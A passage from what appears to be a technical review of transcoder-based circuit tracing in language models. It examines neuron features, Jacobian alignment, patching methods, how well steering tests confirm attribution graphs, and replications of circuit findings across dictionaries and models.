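| Gemma 3 12B | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57.7% | 55% |

Neuron features account for roughly half of late-layer activations in most of these transcoders. Their share rises steadily with the size of the Gemma model in the single layers, but not in the averages. Each neuron feature is active much more often than other features, so they make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of activations, at 7.2% on average in the second half of Gemma 3 4B.

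Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for eight of the nine transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, and about 38% for the ninth. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%. A researcher who traces an output back to the prompt therefore tends to find more neuron features near the start of the trace than near the end.

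A transcoder's neuron feature seems to respond in only some of the contexts where its neuron does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active in the layer.

### Do the other features match the MLP?

Recurrence shows that training reliably finds a feature, but not that the original MLP uses it. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian matrices of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each responds to very small changes in its input. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over the active features:

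$$J_{TC}(x) = \sum_{f\ active} d_f\, e_f^T$$

Here $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $f$. The matrix $d_f e_f^T$ maps a change along the feature's encoder direction to a change along its decoder direction. The researchers flattened the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP into vectors and calculated the cosine similarity between them. The result, which they call Jacobian alignment, is 1 if the two respond to every small change in the same proportions and 0 if their responses are unrelated.

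In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the full transcoder. The neuron features alone gave almost the same value, while the other features alone gave about 0.05. The late layers of the other Gemma Scope transcoders tested showed a similar pattern. Keeping only the most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, gave values 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

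Part of this result follows from the definition of a neuron feature. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron's encoder and decoder also copies that neuron's term. The low score of the other features doesn't follow from the definition. If each of them accurately combined several neurons, it would match a combination of those neurons' terms, and together the features should have a much higher alignment than 0.05.

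However, the test considers only infinitely small changes. An inactive feature adds nothing to the transcoder's Jacobian, even if a slightly larger change in the input would activate it. The features might therefore predict the effects of large interventions better than the Jacobian suggests, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this. Alignment was low even for the whole transcoder. This could be because the features are unfaithful, or because a sparse approximation is supposed to leave out the many weakly active neurons.

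### Starting from the neurons

If features tend to stay near their starting directions, a researcher can influence the dictionary by choosing those directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each encoder to the direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10% noise, and otherwise trained the transcoder as before. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 256,000 features, the share of encoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

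Neuron initialisation left fewer features dead but barely changed the transcoder's performance. At 32 active features per token, FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.209, KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16, and Jacobian alignment rose from 0.225 to 0.238. Two dictionaries with very different encoders can therefore score about equally well on the usual measures, so a good score doesn't show that a dictionary contains the right features.

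For the same reason, the aligned encoders aren't evidence that neurons are the right units. The researchers initialized the encoders to align with neurons, and they may have stayed aligned because little in training pushed them away. The decoders started at zero, so their directions had to be learned, and they aligned with neurons less often. Under the stricter definition, which requires a similarity above 0.6 for both the encoder and the decoder, 69% of the features in one such transcoder were still not neuron features.

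### Does this conflict with feature splitting?

Shabalin and Piotrowski say that feature splitting and absorption "do not appear in our transcoders by default". This only seems to contradict the "during" test, because the two groups were looking for different things.

Ameisen and colleagues started with a concept and found that no single feature covered it. Shabalin and Piotrowski started with neurons instead, and found that in a Gemma Scope transcoder, most neurons with any matching features had about two, one for positive and one for negative activations. They rarely found two features for the same neuron and sign, although they show an example from the line-break features they studied. If the model has no single neuron for "say 'during'", a dictionary could have exactly one feature for every neuron and still need several features to cover the concept.

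Other results in the same paper look more like splitting. A typical neuron feature is active in only some of its neuron's contexts. The paper also matches every feature, not just the neuron features, to the neuron with the most similar weights. In one TopK transcoder, when a feature was active, its matched neuron was among the 128 most active in the layer 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Many features outside the neuron cluster may therefore respond to particular parts of what a neuron does. The strict weight threshold would exclude these features from a count of duplicates.

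They also built a transcoder in which every feature has to work this way. They gave each neuron 16 features, which could be active only when that neuron was among the most active in its layer. FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.221, a modest increase for such a severe restriction. This shows that dividing up neurons is a workable way to build a dictionary, but it doesn't show that ordinary transcoders work this way.

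Differences between the experiments could also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, and Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs with up to 30 million features. Shabalin and Piotrowski mainly used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on small open models, with at most a million features per layer. To find out whether the results really conflict, someone would have to run the "during" test on open PLTs and CLTs of several sizes.

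### Building circuits from neurons instead

If the most stable features are close to neurons, researchers could skip the dictionary and draw the graph from the neurons themselves. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Arora and colleagues did this in 2026 by applying attribution methods developed for transcoders to raw MLP neurons, and in some settings the resulting circuits were as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features.

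Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, that neurons did substantially worse than both kinds of transcoder on every measure. Some of the disagreement may come from how each group chose which neurons to keep. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a fixed activation threshold to zero, which may keep too few neurons in some layers and too many in others, because activations can grow considerably from early to late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead kept the most active neurons in each layer. Even so, at L0 values that give readable graphs, the neurons had lower replacement scores than the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than the TopK ones.

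One clear advantage of neurons is that they are already part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model start with the same units and don't have to choose a seed or dictionary size. They may still choose different thresholds or attribution methods.

The usual objection to using neurons as graph nodes is that they are polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing a language model ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A graph node for a neuron may therefore be easy to interpret when the neuron is strongly active, but can be misleading when it is weakly active.

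Neurons also did well in a test with 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or a particular language. For each task, the researchers selected the single most informative unit and measured how well it separated the two classes. Neurons scored slightly higher on average than transcoder features on all eight models. But a unit can separate two classes by responding to something correlated with the concept, so the test doesn't show that the neurons represent the concepts themselves.

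One small example shows how the choice of units changes a graph. Gemma 3 4B correctly translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three neurons are relevant, and none of them is simply a "red" neuron:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "colour" itself.
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that sound similar, such as "red" and "teddy".

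A graph built from the Gemma Scope transcoder contains three features at this point, one for each neuron, and the feature for neuron 5039 has the same double meaning. A graph built from one of the researchers' own TopK transcoders contains several features whose strongest activations are all on "red". Two of these features don't match any single neuron, but their decoders are close to weighted sums of a few neurons. For one of the two, the closest single neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.73, while a combination of four neurons reached 0.85.

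The TopK graph is easier to read, and its features make sense as the overlap between "red or transparent" and "any colour". But Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence weak. They are unsure whether the original model represents such features or the transcoder has assembled them from neurons that the model uses separately.

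## Do interventions on the original model confirm the circuits?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change what a feature writes inside the original model, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Ameisen and colleagues usually found the effects they expected, but many of those effects were almost certain to appear. Agreement was much weaker many layers after the change, where the outcome was less certain in advance.

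In the best-known test, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such tests are partly independent of the transcoder, because the original model produces the answer even though the features come from the transcoder. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear, so a successful test is stronger evidence when it could easily have failed.

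### Constrained patching

A PLT feature writes to one layer, so a researcher can change its contribution there and let the rest of the model run. A CLT feature can write to several layers. Changing its contribution to all of them as the model runs can count the same effect more than once, because the original model's later layers may already respond to the change in the earlier ones.

Suppose the first MLP layer writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen", and each of the next two layers writes as much as it reads, so they add 1 and 2 units. A CLT feature reconstructs all three contributions. The table shows what each layer writes if a researcher tries to remove the feature.

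| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Subtract the feature's output at each layer during the run | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Clamp each layer to its recorded output minus the feature's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first method, layer 2 reads nothing and so writes nothing, but the researcher still subtracts 1 unit. Layer 3 then amplifies the −1, and the researcher subtracts another 2. These subtractions reverse the "Copenhagen" signal instead of removing it.

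Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, the last method in the table:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs $y^\ell$ and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature $s$, a multiplier $M$ for its activation $a_s$, and the last layer to patch, $k$.
3. At each layer up to $k$ to which the feature writes, clamp the MLP output to

$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M - 1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

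4. Let the original MLPs after layer $k$ compute their outputs as usual, with the attention patterns still fixed at their recorded values.

A multiplier of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it. The researcher then runs the transcoder's encoders on the new activations to see how later features have changed.

The drawback of clamping is that layers up to $k$ can't respond to the change. If a researcher patches layers 1 to 5 and a feature in layer 3 changes, the patch overwrites any effect the feature would have had on the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5. If $k$ is the last layer, the researcher has fixed every MLP output and is no longer testing how the original MLPs respond.

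The choice of $k$ matters for the acronym prompt that 18L completes with "DAG". According to the prompt's graph, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say DA_". Suppressing "Analytics" should therefore have about the same effect on the answer for any $k$ shortly before layer 13, and a smaller effect as $k$ approaches the last layer.

### Iterative patching

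The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the patched range after each change. If a feature in layer 1 changes two features in layer 2, their new values affect layer 3, and so on. At the end of the range, the researcher inserts the resulting residual stream into the original model.

This captures indirect effects within the range, but it uses the transcoder to calculate them, so the test relies on the approximation it is supposed to check. Repeated encoding and decoding also lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better suited to checking a graph's edges.

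### Does influence in the graph predict the effect of removing a feature?

The case studies test specific claims about individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests, each on 20 prompts, removing every feature one at a time.

In the first, they measured how much each removal changed the model's output, using KL divergence. They compared this with three possible predictors: the feature's total influence on the output along all paths in the graph, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Total influence predicted the effect best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. Multi-step paths therefore contain information about the original model that direct edges do not.

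In the second test, the researchers took pairs of features, removed the earlier one by patching three layers starting at the layer where it reads, and measured the relative change in the later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, averaged over the prompts. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by influence gave the same order as ranking them by measured change.

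That is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important connections, but a ranking can be correct even when the predicted sizes are wrong. The test also used absolute values, as the influence scores do, so a graph with the wrong sign on every edge would get the same correlation.

Some of the agreement also results from the method itself. When the later feature reads from a layer within the patched range, or from the layer just after it, clamping prevents indirect effects and leaves only direct ones, which the method makes follow the graph's edges. A separate correlation for pairs whose later feature reads from a layer further on would show how well the graphs predict effects that depend on the original MLPs.

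### Does the local replacement model respond like the original?

A third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in both models, then subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its new ones. They tried three kinds of change: one along a random direction, one along a feature's encoder direction, and one to an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic.

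One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the cosine similarity varied between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

To see what these figures mean, let $p$ be the change in the local replacement model, $t$ the change in the original, $r$ the ratio of their lengths, and $c$ their cosine similarity. If the error is measured relative to $\|t\|^2$, then

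$$\frac{\|p - t\|^2}{\|t\|^2} = r^2 - 2rc + 1$$

With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the error is 0.4. The reported averages are therefore what we would expect if the predicted change were about the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the true change. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The predicted direction got gradually worse over further layers, while the errors in size could become "catastrophically detrimental", in the researchers' words. For example, if $c = 0.8$ but the predicted change is twice as long as the true one, the formula gives an error of 1.8, which is worse than predicting no change.

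A high cosine similarity can also overstate how well the transcoders respond. If the activations come from the residual stream, they include the vector the researcher injected, which both models carry forward. Suppose this vector has length 1 and the original MLPs add a perpendicular response of length 0.75. A replacement model whose transcoders didn't respond would still get a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36. Comparing only the changes in MLP outputs would avoid this problem.

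### PLTs, CLTs and dictionary size

The same test gives a rare direct comparison of PLTs and CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found that both predicted the direction of the changes about equally well. PLTs had a lower error one layer after the intervention, but errors in the largest PLTs built up slightly faster after several layers.

The early advantage of PLTs makes sense because CLT features can't respond to changes that happen after they read their input. CLTs may benefit later from their shorter paths, as Ameisen and colleagues suggest.

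If the 18L CLT skipped steps far more often than the PLTs, we might expect it to respond much less accurately to changes made partway through the model. The similar directions are some evidence against such a large difference, but they don't rule out skipped steps in particular circuits, because the results average over many features and layers.

Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but did not predict the model's responses better. They predicted the direction of the responses about equally well across dictionary sizes, with the largest dictionaries slightly worse, and errors in magnitude compounded more severely.

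### Why the predictions drift

**Fixed error vectors.** Write the error at a layer as $e(x) = MLP(x) - TC(x)$. If an intervention changes the MLP's input by $\delta$, the original MLP's output changes by $MLP(x + \delta) - MLP(x)$ and the transcoder's by $TC(x + \delta) - TC(x)$. The difference between these two changes is

$$e(x + \delta) - e(x)$$

The local replacement model assumes that this difference is zero. For a CLT, features from earlier layers also contribute to the reconstruction, but the problem is the same. The accuracy of the predicted intervention effects depends on how much the error changes with the input, not on how large it is. Replacement scores come from an unchanged prompt, so they don't measure this change and can't show how well a graph predicts interventions. The Jacobian comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski tests the same mismatch for very small changes.

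The local replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, so after an intervention it still divides the residual stream by its size before the intervention. Suppose an intervention adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a stream of length 10. The stream's length rises to 14.1, so in the original model every existing signal reaches later layers about 29% weaker. The local replacement model omits this reduction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why it gets the size of the changes so badly wrong even when their direction is roughly right.

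A graph normally includes only the features that are active on the prompt, but an intervention can activate others. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are therefore inactive and missing from the graph. If a researcher suppresses the features for him, the "can't answer" features may become active and change the reply in a way the graph doesn't show. Newly active features can also compensate for the intervention and make its effect smaller than expected. The local replacement model allows inactive features to switch on, so this is mainly a problem for predictions made from the graph.

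Frozen attention patterns don't add to the measured drift because the researchers froze them in the original model too, so these tests don't measure how the model would respond if its attention could change. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, activating "correct answer" features on option C makes the model answer "C". With attention patterns frozen, the answer can't change, so a standard steering test would miss the effect of these features.

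### How much does a successful steering test show?

Suppose a graph says that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. If a researcher clamps every MLP output between A and B, the change in B's pre-activation has to be

$$\Delta h_B = (M - 1)\,A_{A \to B}$$

apart from any effect of normalisation. This follows from the definition of an edge. In the earlier two-dimensional example, one feature contributed 2.4 of another's total input of 4.5. Removing the first feature lowers the total to 2.1 however the original MLPs work. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects. The informative part of the test is whether C and the answer also change, since that depends on how the original model processes the change in B.

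Some predictions that an intervention will change nothing are also guaranteed to come true. In the prompt *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of*, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly affected the answer but affected the other group less. Ameisen and colleagues take this as confirmation of two parallel paths. But "sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a language model, so features at "sport" couldn't have affected features at "Jordan" whatever the circuit was.

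Unusual predictions provide better evidence. On the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the separate paths would suggest. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

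Several choices also make a positive result easier to get.

To change the output, researchers often have to reverse a feature, not just remove it. In the acronym circuit, suppressing "say _A" with a multiplier of −1 barely affected the answer, but a multiplier of −5 had a larger effect. When researchers add a feature to a prompt, they also often have to set its activation well above its usual range.

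This may be because the graph is right but incomplete. If a feature supplies 4 units of a signal and an error node supplies another 4, setting the feature to zero removes only half of the signal, while multiplying it by −1 makes it supply −4, which cancels the rest. But a JumpReLU feature is never negative in normal use, and a large enough push in any of many directions could disrupt the answer. Pushing unrelated features equally hard would help distinguish the two explanations.

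**Choosing the best layer.** Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Suppose a feature has no real role, but each of ten end layers has an independent 10% chance of producing an effect that looks convincing. The chance that at least one does is 65%. Effects at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but reporting only the largest effect still biases the test towards confirming the feature's hypothesised role.

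Researchers usually change a whole supernode and check only whether other supernodes become more or less active. The graph gives a numerical prediction for every pair of features, but most of these predictions are not tested.

An intervention can also seem to confirm a circuit that reaches the right answer by a wrong route. In the Boolean network with two known steps, suppose a CLT feature is active only on the input 1, −1, 1, −1 and writes $e$, $g$ and the final value $i$. Its graph wrongly shows the feature writing $i$ directly. If a researcher removes the feature from the first layer, $e$ and $g$ become zero, so the original second layer computes $i = 0$, which is also what the graph predicts.

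Lange and colleagues use a stricter definition of a faithful circuit, which requires its features to match the intermediate steps that ablating the model's own components would reveal. The earlier test of erasing only $g$ between the two layers exposes the mistake. They did not run this kind of test when they steered the MIT licence features.

### Testing the step in between

Direct effects prove little, so one stricter test is to block the indirect effects and see what is lost. Hanna and Ameisen did this in their study of planning in Qwen-3. Given *Someone who handles financial records is*, a model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an".

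The researchers used a fixed rule to select features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least 5 of their 10 top-activating texts. They set these features to zero on prompts that the model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts that it got wrong. On prompts that required "an", zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the answer was "a", the more common article. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did harm too, but multiplying them didn't help.

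Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Removing the planning features now harmed the answer less, and boosting them made it worse about as often as better. If the "accountant" features had promoted "an" directly, freezing the other features should have made little difference. This comparison is much better evidence for the intermediate step than a change in the answer alone, although a fivefold boost still pushes the model into an unusual state.

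### Stronger baselines

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining interpretability results in plain language, also compares its circuits with random ones. Removing the features and paths identified with a CLT changed the output probability far more than removing random features or edges. Random selection is a weak baseline, because most active features probably have little to do with a given answer, so a simpler selection method might have beaten it too.

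*DifFRACT* (2026) tests the graph against simpler methods, using per-layer transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1. The generator often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The researchers tried to correct such mistakes by suppressing one feature for red and three others. They kept the number of features and the suppression strength constant and changed only how they chose the other three. For each condition, they generated 240 images from eight prompts, and an annotator labelled them without knowing which method had produced them.

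| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Strongest activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph was not significantly better than co-activation at producing the requested colour, but it destroyed the object less often. Tracing the circuit therefore seems to have made the intervention more precise. On two other image generators, the graph also had a larger advantage in colour, but a vision-language model judged those images. Co-activation ignores the connections between features but achieved most of the rise from 36.2% to 82.1%, so that rise alone is not strong support for the graph.

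The same work also tested a prediction that an intervention would have no effect. The graph for a cat feature included a feature active on the word "dog" that inhibited cat features. Reversing this feature on dog prompts should not be enough to produce a cat, since other features still represent the dog, and it produced none in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat, while combining the two interventions produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test used weaker multipliers than the separate ones, so it doesn't isolate the inhibitory feature's contribution, but it supports a more specific claim than "suppressing a cat feature removes cats".

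### The choice of intervention

Even a well-controlled result applies only to the interventions that the researchers tried. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes a statistical framework that makes this explicit. Researchers define how each intervention on the explanation corresponds to one in the original network, then measure how similar the outcomes are. In one example, they swap parts of the network's internal state between two inputs. Swapping each part with a probability of 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping it with a probability of 0.5, so a guarantee for the first doesn't cover the second. Likewise, correctly predicting the effect of removing features would not show that an attribution graph can predict the effect of multiplying them by −5.

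*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether their components are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. A circuit that fails a test of necessity may still be correct. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms working in parallel, in which case the model could lose a real one and still give the right answer.

The type of intervention can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) takes circuits with known mechanisms, edits them to make alternatives of the same size, and checks whether faithfulness scores match how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on new examples. Some altered circuits scored higher than the known mechanism even though they reproduced much less of the behaviour. On a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something,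 replacing components with their average values led to this misranking in 33.9% of comparisons, while setting them to zero led to it in 3.9%. Attribution graphs use different units, so these rates may not apply to them, but their steering tests also depend on the multiplier, the end layer and whether attention is frozen.

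## Which circuit findings have been reproduced with another dictionary?

When researchers repeat a circuit study with different units, they usually find the same main concepts, but not always the same steps between them. Few of these studies isolate the effect of the dictionary. A clean test would change only the dictionary and keep the model, the prompt, the attribution method, the pruning thresholds and the rule for grouping features fixed. Any difference between the two resulting graphs would then come from the dictionary.

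Many replications change the model as well as the dictionary. If the findings agree, the mechanism is probably general, although two dictionaries trained in similar ways could lead to the same mistake. If the findings disagree, the models may work differently, or one of the dictionaries may have omitted a real step or introduced a spurious one.

Two examples come close to the full standard. For the MIT licence, PLT and CLT graphs disagreed about the role of grammar, and for the Russian word for "red", two PLTs divided the same neurons' work differently. The other cases are less direct, though some keep the model fixed by comparing a dictionary with the model's own neurons.

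| Finding | First found with | Repeated with | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Neurons | Three PLTs | Yes, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Choosing a later year | Neurons | A CLT | Yes, GPT-2 small |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | A CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku | A CLT and an unspecified dictionary on Gemma 2 2B | Only for the two repeats |
| Predicting line breaks | Features of Claude 3.5 Haiku | A PLT on Gemma 3 4B | No |
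| Planning a word ahead | A CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku | PLTs on Qwen-3 | No |
| Order in which memory circuits appear | PLTs on Qwen-3 | PLTs on Gemma-3 | No |

### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. The neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and their activity is periodic, with periods from 2 to 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds similarly to numbers that are ten apart.

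Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for this mechanism in three transcoders for the same layer. One was their own, with 262,144 features, and two came from the public LlamaScope collection, with 32,768 and 131,072. They measured how much of each feature's decoder direction $d$ lies in the subspace:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\|R^T d\|}{\|d\|}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A direction entirely inside the subspace scores 1, while a random direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional stream would score about $\sqrt{16/4096}$, or 0.06. In the three dictionaries, 50, 48 and 87 features passed a cut-off of 0.4. These features covered the same periods as the neurons, and most of them closely matched one of the 28.

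The researchers tested the effect of removing these features in the dictionary that had 87 of them. The decoders of 63 of these features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a neuron's decoder, and the other 24 had lower similarities.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
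| All 87 features | 30.6% |

Removing all 87 features did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so this dictionary contains most of the mechanism. If the weaker matches did nothing, removing all 87 features should have left accuracy near 75%, but it fell another 45 points, to 30.6%. This suggests that the weaker matches contribute something the model needs only when the close matches are removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead regard the weaker matches as artifacts of incomplete training, and their main text attributes the 30.6% result to the close matches, which the table doesn't support.

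Across sums of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the close matches' activations had an average correlation of 0.78 with their neurons' activations. Only 10 of the 24 weaker matches were active on any of these sums, and predicting their activations required all 28 neurons together.

This is good evidence that different dictionaries can represent the same known mechanism. But the researchers already knew which layer and subspace to search, so it doesn't show that someone with only an attribution graph would have found the periodic structure. The periods become visible only across many sums, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes $x + y$.

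### Choosing a later year in GPT-2

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that a group of MLP neurons promotes later years and suppresses earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that had 589,824 features and an L0 of 79 over all layers.

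They built one graph, for the prompt with 1711, and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the first year and measured how much each feature directly promoted every possible second year $t$:

$$\text{effect}(f, t) = a_f \left(\sum_{i \ge \ell} W_{dec,f}^{\ell \to i}\right) \cdot u_t$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $\ell$ is the layer it reads from, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of the year $t$. The sum covers everything the feature writes to later layers.

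The CLT features were relevant to the task. One in layer 8 suppressed years up to about 12 and promoted later ones, most strongly those above 60. The texts that activated it most contained late years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another feature was active only when the first year was between 6 and 14, and promoted completions from about 10 to 30.

The layer 8 feature promoted the same years whatever the first year was, even 62 after 90. Goodfire found this puzzling, but it follows from the formula. The first year affects only $a_f$, which scales a fixed pattern of promoted and suppressed years, so no single feature can move the boundary between them. A single neuron has the same limit because it also writes a fixed vector. The comparison therefore has to come from several features or neurons that respond to different first years.

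The narrow range of some features is a more meaningful difference. If every feature covered only nine first years, it would take about 11 features to cover the model's 100 possible inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that sparse training encourages features to specialise in this way. But the two studies also selected their units differently. The neuron study combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire started from the single year 11, which favours features specific to numbers near 11. Repeating Goodfire's selection with many years would show how much of the difference remains.

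The CLT also had parity features, one of which promoted even years after odd ones. This feature doesn't help with the task, and the graph can't show whether the original model uses such a rule or the CLT introduced it.

### Finding Texas between Dallas and Austin

Graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both include a "Texas" step when the models are asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues don't specify which dictionary they used for the Gemma graph, although the first release of their tool used PLTs.

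In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) graphed a slightly different wording of the prompt with the 2.5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B. To avoid grouping features by hand, they ran four or five related prompts and recorded where each feature was most active. For example, one feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt and on various words just before "capital" in the others, so their labelling rules named it "say 'capital'". The procedure placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin".

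This shows that a CLT doesn't always absorb the intermediate concept. To test the feature labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state's prompt and amplified those for another's, while allowing attention to change. The model then gave the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used the most influential features regardless of label.

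The high success rate supports the labels but not necessarily the step from state to capital. A pair counted as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and amplifying "Austin" features could produce the answer without going through "Texas". Comparing PLT and CLT graphs would require the success rate for the state features alone, with the same wording for both.

### Line breaks in a second model

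To predict where the next line starts in text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line has. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular positions in a line. The model represents the character count along a curve in the residual stream, and these features together follow that curve.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same structure in Gemma 3 4B with a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded how often each feature was active at each position. In layer 20, they picked the eight features with the cleanest peaks. Seven of these tracked the activity of a single neuron, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.98.

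The position features and the curve therefore recur in a different model with a different dictionary, and the neuron comparison shows that most of these eight features are not artifacts of the transcoder. But these eight were the clearest cases. Of the 142 features across all layers that passed a looser test for a peak, only 27 (19%) were neuron features.

In Gemma, the curve formed a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22 of 34, much later than in Haiku. Both the model and the dictionary changed, so the features alone can't show which one caused the difference. But the spiral comes from the model's own activations, which suggests that the model is the cause. The causal evidence in these layers is also weak, because switching off the position neurons made line-break predictions only slightly less accurate.

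### Planning and memory across model families

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A "rabbit" feature becomes active before the second line begins, and changing that feature alters both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen call the effect on the rhyme forward planning and the effect on the earlier words backward planning, and they say that a model plans only if it shows both.

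Part of this result carried over to the Qwen-3 models. Like the "rabbit" features in Haiku, the features that help a model choose "an" before "accountant" represent the planned word in any context, not only when the model is planning. The results for couplets differed. Hanna and Ameisen tested 985 first lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. These models' circuits tracked the rhyme and the approaching end of the line, but the models rarely shaped the rest of the line to suit the planned word.

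The PLTs may have missed backward planning in the couplets that a CLT would have revealed. It seems at least as likely that the models differ, because planning on the simpler tasks also depended on model size. Smaller Qwen-3 models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog" even when they could work out the number, and this failure is visible in their output without a transcoder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a CLT on Qwen-3 14B and repeat both tasks. The "accountant" circuit would be especially informative, since a CLT might merge the planned word with the later step that promotes "an".

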